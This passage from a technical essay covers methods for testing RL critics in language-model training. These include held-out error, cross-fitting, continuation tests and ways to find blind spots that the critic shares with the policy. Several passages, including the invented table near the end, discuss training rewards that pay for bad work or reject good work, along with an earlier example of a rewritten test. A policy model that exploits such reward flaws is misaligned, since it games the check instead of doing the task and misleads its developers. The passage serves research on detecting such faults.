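Wang and colleagues found in October 2026 that a PPO critic predicted the direction of change no better than chance, but sampling noise makes this result harder to interpret. At the last checkpoint, they excluded about half the intervals because the measured success rate was identical at both ends. Some of the remaining changes were smaller than their sampling error. This noise pulls any critic's score toward 50%, though it cannot explain a score below that, such as the 45.9% at the end of training.

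They also compared critics while holding the policy fixed. Their critic got the direction right 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for a standard critic trained with the same loss. Counting only changes larger than one standard error, it was right 53.9% of the time, against 51.1%. In full training runs, its lead over PPO was 4 to 7 points. These differences are small compared with the gains in mathematics scores. The new critic improved accuracy on the sign of the advantage much more, by 15 to 20 points. At λ = 1 that sign depends on the overall level of the prediction, so a more accurate overall level may explain more of the gain than better tracking of individual steps.

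### Validation error and cross-fitting

Other kinds of held-out test need no extra continuations. The simplest is to set aside some of the agent's experience and measure the critic's loss on it. In *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (2023), Li, Kumar and colleagues studied this for SAC. In principle, SAC should learn from less data if it updates its networks more often per step of experience, but in practice too many updates make the agent worse. They replayed the same recorded data to agents with four different update rates, which ruled out poor exploration as the only cause. They then shuffled the data, which ruled out changes in the data over time.

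They next asked which measurement was best for choosing the update rate. They scored each measurement by the average rank of the agents chosen with it, from 1 for the best agent to 4 for the worst.

| Measurement | One swimming task | Seven tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-step error on held-out data | 1.36 | 1.61 |
| One-step error on training data | 2.44 | 1.70 |
| Critic's bias against real returns | 2.22 | 1.70 |
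| How much higher the critic rates the policy's actions than the recorded ones | 2.28 | 1.82 |

Held-out error was clearly best on the swimming task, but its lead across all seven tasks was small. Li, Kumar and colleagues then used it to choose among agents during training. A simple comparison of errors would favour agents that had learned nothing, because one-step errors tend to grow as an agent collects larger rewards. They avoided this by having all the agents learn from shared experience. The method had the best average rank over 13 tasks, although it chose badly on one, in which the agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum.

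One-step error is a weak test of whether a critic is right, because the target contains the critic's own prediction for the next state. Suppose every attempt lasts 100 steps and ends with a reward of 0.4, and the critic predicts 0.9 throughout. With γ = 1, the one-step error is 0 for 99 steps and 0.5 at the last, so the mean squared error is 0.0025, compared with 0.25 when predictions are measured against real returns. A critic whose targets use λ = 1 avoids this problem, because its held-out loss compares predictions with real returns.

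Cross-fitting ensures that no critic scores data it trained on. In *PAVE*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use it to decide which parts of a robot's past attempts are worth repeating. They split the attempts into two groups, train a critic on each, and score every attempt with the critic trained on the other group. A 20-step segment scores well if the predicted value rises by more than a penalty for the time taken. The predictions at the start and end of a segment come from the same critic, so a constant offset cancels. The top 30% of segments get a positive label and the rest get a negative one. The policy trains on all the segments with the label as an input, and the label is always positive when the robot is in use.

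A critic that had memorised a failed attempt could predict failure from the first frame to the last, so no single movement would appear to do any harm, not even the one that dropped the object. Holding out the scored attempt prevents this error, because a critic that has never seen the attempt has to judge from the images. But both critics learn from the same robot's experience, and Zhao and colleagues write that cross-fitting prevents an episode from fitting itself, "not bias or poor support".

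PPO already does something similar, because it computes advantages from predictions made before the critic trains on the new batch, but the protection is incomplete when problems recur. In Kazemnejad and colleagues' runs, the policy attempted every problem 64 times, so the critic could have already trained on a problem even when the attempt was new. A held-out test should therefore exclude whole problems. Wang and colleagues tested direction on training problems, so their result does not measure how the critic handles new ones.

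### Situations and flaws that these tests miss

All the continuation tests described so far start from states that the policy itself reached. If a situation arises in one response out of 5,000, a random sample of 1,024 responses has an 81% chance of missing it. Even if it appears, it has almost no effect on the average error. Testing on new problems only partly helps. In Shan and colleagues' test of unfamiliar problems, the same policy wrote all the partial solutions, so the states were still ones that it tends to reach.

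Ranking tests have the same limitation. The candidates are sampled from the policy, so a step the policy takes once in 10,000 samples has less than a 0.1% chance of being among eight candidates. In the earlier example of the agent that always patches timing faults immediately, the test would compare several ways of patching but never check how the critic scores reproducing the bug first.

Checking the critic only at intervals also hides some of its errors. If the policy makes a mistake and corrects it between two measured points, the success rate may be the same at both, even if the critic missed a large drop and a large recovery.

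Held-out testing also misses a flaw in the reward if the same checker scores both the continuations and the critic's training data, as in the earlier example of the rewritten test. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes failures that the right check of the available signals could reveal from "structural" failures that no available signal can reveal. A critic's error on an unusual state is normally the first kind, because developers can construct the state and run continuations from it. A reward flaw is structural as long as the training reward is the only record of what happened, so developers need another kind of measurement to find it.

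### Designing a test for shared blind spots

Testing for shared blind spots requires states that the policy would not reach by itself. Partial solutions from other models, people or earlier versions of the policy are easy to use for this, because a language model can continue any text. The policy under test must finish these solutions. If the original author finished them, the results would measure that author's chance of success, which the critic was never trained to predict.

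The nearest published example is a check by Li and colleagues, who used critics from several stages of training to score attempts by ten different actors. Each actor made 32 attempts at each of 512 problems. Between training steps 200 and 300, the critic became better at ranking attempts but worse at predicting absolute levels. Of the attempts it scored above the threshold for a reward, 80% were correct at step 200 and only 54% at step 300. The later critic would have looked better in a test that reported only ranking. Cut-off attempts also inflated the ranking results, because they were rarely correct and easy to score low. Among finished attempts at the same problem, the critics ranked a correct one above a wrong one 61% to 76% of the time. The check covered whole attempts, so it does not show whether the critics detected mistakes as they happened.

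States from other authors may still miss the worst errors. KataGo's blind spot became visible only when an opponent was trained to find it, and developers could search for partial solutions that the critic rates highly but the policy fails to complete. This search would also select states where the critic only appears wrong because of sampling error. If 1,000 states each had a true value of 0.5 and the critic predicted them all perfectly, measuring each with 32 continuations would still produce a largest apparent overestimate of about 0.29. Developers therefore have to repeat the measurement with fresh continuations for every state they select.

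At each state, the testers need to try actions that the policy neglects. They can take alternatives from another model or a human expert, add each one to the text, and let the policy continue. This gives estimates of Q(s, a) for the policy's usual action and Q(s, b) for the alternative, and so of the mistake D(s) defined earlier. They can then compare how often the critic's error favours the usual action at states where that action is a mistake with how often it does so at other states.

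The test needs separate sets of continuations for identifying the policy's mistakes and measuring the critic's errors. Suppose that both actions are always worth 0.5, the critic values them correctly, and each is tested with 128 continuations. If the same continuations are used for both purposes and errors above 0.1 are counted, chance alone will make the critic appear to hide about 11% of the policy's "mistakes" and to make no such error elsewhere. This happens because a lucky result for the alternative action creates both the apparent mistake and the apparent error in the critic. With fresh continuations for the second measurement, the rate is about 5.5% in both groups, which correctly indicates no shared blind spot. Using two sets for 1,000 states with two actions each takes 512,000 continuations, less than a tenth of what Wang and colleagues used.

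The outcomes also need to be checked with a method not used in training, such as hidden software tests, a formal proof checker or human review. Recording the training reward alongside the independent result shows where a fault lies, as in these invented cases.

| Critic's prediction | Success rate by the training reward | Success rate by the independent judge | Fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | None |
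| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | The critic overrates the state |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | The reward pays for bad work, and the critic predicts it correctly |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | The reward rejects good work, and the critic predicts it correctly |

A stronger model might serve as the judge of finished work, but its score for a half-finished solution cannot replace the continuations. In Shan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 had a squared error of 0.129 even when the prompt gave the policy's size and recent success rate, compared with 0.051 for their trained critic.

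If the rate of hidden mistakes is high, the testers could look for the cause by running a second critic on the same states. This critic would differ from the first in one respect, such as having separate layers, a different base model or training data from several policies. If it detects mistakes that the first one misses, that difference is a likely cause.
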